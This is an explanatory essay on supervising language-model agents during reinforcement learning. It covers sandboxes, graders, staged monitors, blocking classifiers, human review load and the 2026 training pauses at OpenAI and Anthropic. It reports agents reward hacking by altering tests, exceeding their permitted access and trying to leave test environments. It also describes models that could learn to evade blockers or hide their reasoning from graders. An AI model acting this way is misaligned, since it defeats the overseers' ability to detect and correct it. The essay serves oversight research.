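Software that acts only through a computer can also do harm while it gathers experience. A language model is a neural network that continues text. It becomes an *agent* when another program carries out the commands it writes, such as to run code or open a web page, and returns the results to the model.

Suppose an agent's task is to fix a web shop's program that sometimes charges customers twice. The agent writes a command to list the files, and a *sandbox* executes it. OpenAI describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that restrict what code a model can run. The software running the agent adds the list of files to the model's text. The agent then opens one of the files and keeps issuing commands until it reports that it has finished. The state is all the text so far, the action is the next command, and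 the trajectory is the whole transcript. A *grader*, often a set of automatic tests, then assigns the reward.

In a common training method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is scored by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so each pass scores +0.625 and each failure −0.375. Training then makes everything the agent wrote in the passing attempts more likely. If the agent also deleted a shop's order records in one of those attempts, the deletion becomes more likely too, unless the grader checks for it.

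The updated model then produces the next batch, so this is not offline learning. A team can first train an agent offline on transcripts from people or an older model, but once the agent starts practising, every update changes the policy that collects the data. The two-part cost model would require validating each policy separately, which is impractical because a run can have hundreds of updates.

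### More transcripts than anyone can read

The following figures are invented for illustration. If each update uses 10,000 trajectories and a person needs ten minutes to read one, reading them all takes about 1,667 hours per update, or a 40-hour week for 42 people. Reading every trajectory in a run of 500 updates would take more than 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work for one person.

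Reading a random 1% of the trajectories in a batch cuts the work to 17 hours per update. But if only one trajectory contains a harmful action, the sample has a 1% chance of including it.

Ten minutes may also be far too little. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses agents that work alone for hours, days or weeks. It argues that approving one action at a time, the usual safeguard for AI assistants, is no longer enough for these agents, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result that nobody would approve. The same problem arises at the dock when a robot picks up a load too heavy for its brakes, long before it reaches the ramp.

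OpenAI paused internal use of one such model and added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. With the safeguards, the system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. The evidence is modest because OpenAI's post gives no catch rate and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. The monitor also supervised employees' use of the model, whereas in training there is usually no user to answer an alert.

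### Machines that watch every step

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages for use during training. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of its GPT-6 Astra.

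People respond after the system detects a concern, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the detection. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 360 commands in that hour. The teams can limit the damage and stop the run, but a separate safeguard has to contain the first harmful command.

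*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes a faster safeguard that resembles HIRL's blocker. Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to leave the test environment or unexpected internet access during tests of unreleased models. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments.

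A model that trains under a blocker may learn to get past it, as the Road Runner learner did. Anthropic says it modified the training version of its blocker to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but doesn't explain how. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines address a related risk. They recommend that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a grader punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it, and the monitor would lose some of its best evidence.

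Automated monitoring also takes compute, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the compute used for the monitored *inference* (running the model rather than updating it). If the monitored agents use 1,000 processor-hours, the monitor adds about 200. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so the total compute used for monitoring is unknown.

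### What is left for people to review

Suppose five of the 10,000 trajectories are harmful, and a monitor catches all five but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. A person then has about 105 trajectories to read, which takes 17.5 hours instead of 1,667. But 95% of the flags are false, so a hurried reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

Anthropic reports a problem of this kind with its reviews of training *environments*, each of which consists of a task, its sandbox and its grader. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or why.

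Checking environments is still a sensible use of people's time, because one check covers every trajectory the environment produces. If the 10,000 trajectories come from 1,000 environments, checking each environment for an hour takes 1,000 hours once, while reading the trajectories takes 1,667 hours after every update. But a check can go out of date, because a more capable policy may find a way to cheat that its predecessor never tried.

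By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than the available reviewers could vet them. Many of the problems in these environments involved *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by changing the web shop's tests instead of its program. During an overhaul that spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings.

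To test what happens when flawed environments pass review, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be open to reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model would take harmful actions to complete its tasks. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment used a much higher concentration of flawed environments than a normal training run would, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it usually is. A reviewer who mistakenly approves a flawed environment can therefore affect how the model behaves outside that environment.

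### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, both laboratories paused parts of their training to improve these safeguards. The summer and September pauses followed incidents in which agents went beyond the access their developers meant to give them. The table draws on the two companies' own accounts, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and for September on The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

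| Laboratory and time | What stopped | How long | What had to be in place first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to production training environments | About a month | A rebuilt system and renewed approval of each repaired environment |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier; for some, manual review |
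| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Attack tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

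These durations are only a rough measure of cost, because smaller training runs continued during OpenAI's summer pause and much of the time went into rebuilding infrastructure rather than watching agents. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, but deciding which research workloads could resume was slower because it examined each one separately. On 18 August, a significant number were still waiting.

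Neither company has published a total in hours or money. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports experts' estimates that the computing power for investigating the July incident alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding staff time and the delay to research. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. If each spent eight weeks on it, the total would be 48,000 hours, the time needed to read every transcript from 29 of the illustrative updates. The work covered the whole company's security, so only part of it relates to training, but much of what the engineers built should last through many more than 29 updates.

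By the autumn, OpenAI wanted to require a written safety argument before a large training run could go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that every frontier reinforcement learning run have a structured *safety case* before it continues, like those used in other safety-critical industries. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. A colleague who did not help write the case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the set time.

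A safety case of this kind covers a training run, which produces many policies that did not exist when the leaders approved the run. It therefore has to rest mostly on safeguards that stay in place when the policy changes, such as the sandbox, the monitor and the rule for pausing. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough but considers them far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully implements them.

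OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that models now need a safety review to advance to each new stage, from research to internal use to release. It also says that the company has its strongest models continuously attack the training environment, because a sandbox that contained an older model may not contain a newer one. Both claims are OpenAI's own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (October 2026) reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its production safeguards.

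### Requests for permission

An agent can also stop and ask a person before it does something sensitive. With five requests per trajectory and ten seconds per answer, answering the requests for a batch of 10,000 trajectories would take 139 hours, a twelfth of the time needed to read the whole batch. Ten seconds is enough to read a command, but often not enough to find out why the agent proposed it.

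It is hard to establish how carefully people answer such requests. None of the posts by OpenAI and Anthropic reports how long people take or how often they approve something harmful, although OpenAI's safeguards for released models partly depend on people answering carefully. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. The user wants the task finished, which makes them less likely to check the action strictly.

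A high approval rate would not prove that reviewers are careless. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, only slightly fewer than someone who approves everything without reading. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to insert harmful requests at a realistically low rate and count how many of these the reviewers approve, much as the hazard experiments did with drivers.

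### Where agents differ from robots

The dock's supervisor faces most of these difficulties too: too much to watch, few real dangers, and a policy that keeps changing. But a robot fleet is limited by the number of robots, while a laboratory can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. If 10,000 copies each issue a command every ten seconds, they produce 1,000 commands a second. Even if only 1% of those went to people, they would receive ten requests a second. The copies also share the same policy, so a flaw can appear in many of them before anyone has read the first alert.

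Delay is much less of a problem for a language-model agent than for a moving robot, because a sandbox can hold a command until a classifier or a person has checked it. Blocking each dangerous action is therefore more practical here than in the HIRL experiments, where the games had to be slowed down. The exception is when the agent is working with a live system that keeps changing while the command is held.

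Many mistakes are also reversible. Engineers can delete a damaged sandbox and start a fresh copy, whereas wear and stuck objects interrupt a robot's training. Engineers can also restore an earlier policy. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in its Mythos Preview model, discarded three days of training, and resumed from a saved version that had not learned the behaviour.

None of this can undo a message an agent has sent to a stranger or a change it has made to someone else's computer. OpenAI therefore concludes in its November post that frontier training should have no live internet access, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an "offline world" for that training. This makes training more like practice in a simulator, and it probably has the same weakness. An agent that has practised only on stored pages may not encounter a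 changed website, or a person who replies, until after training.
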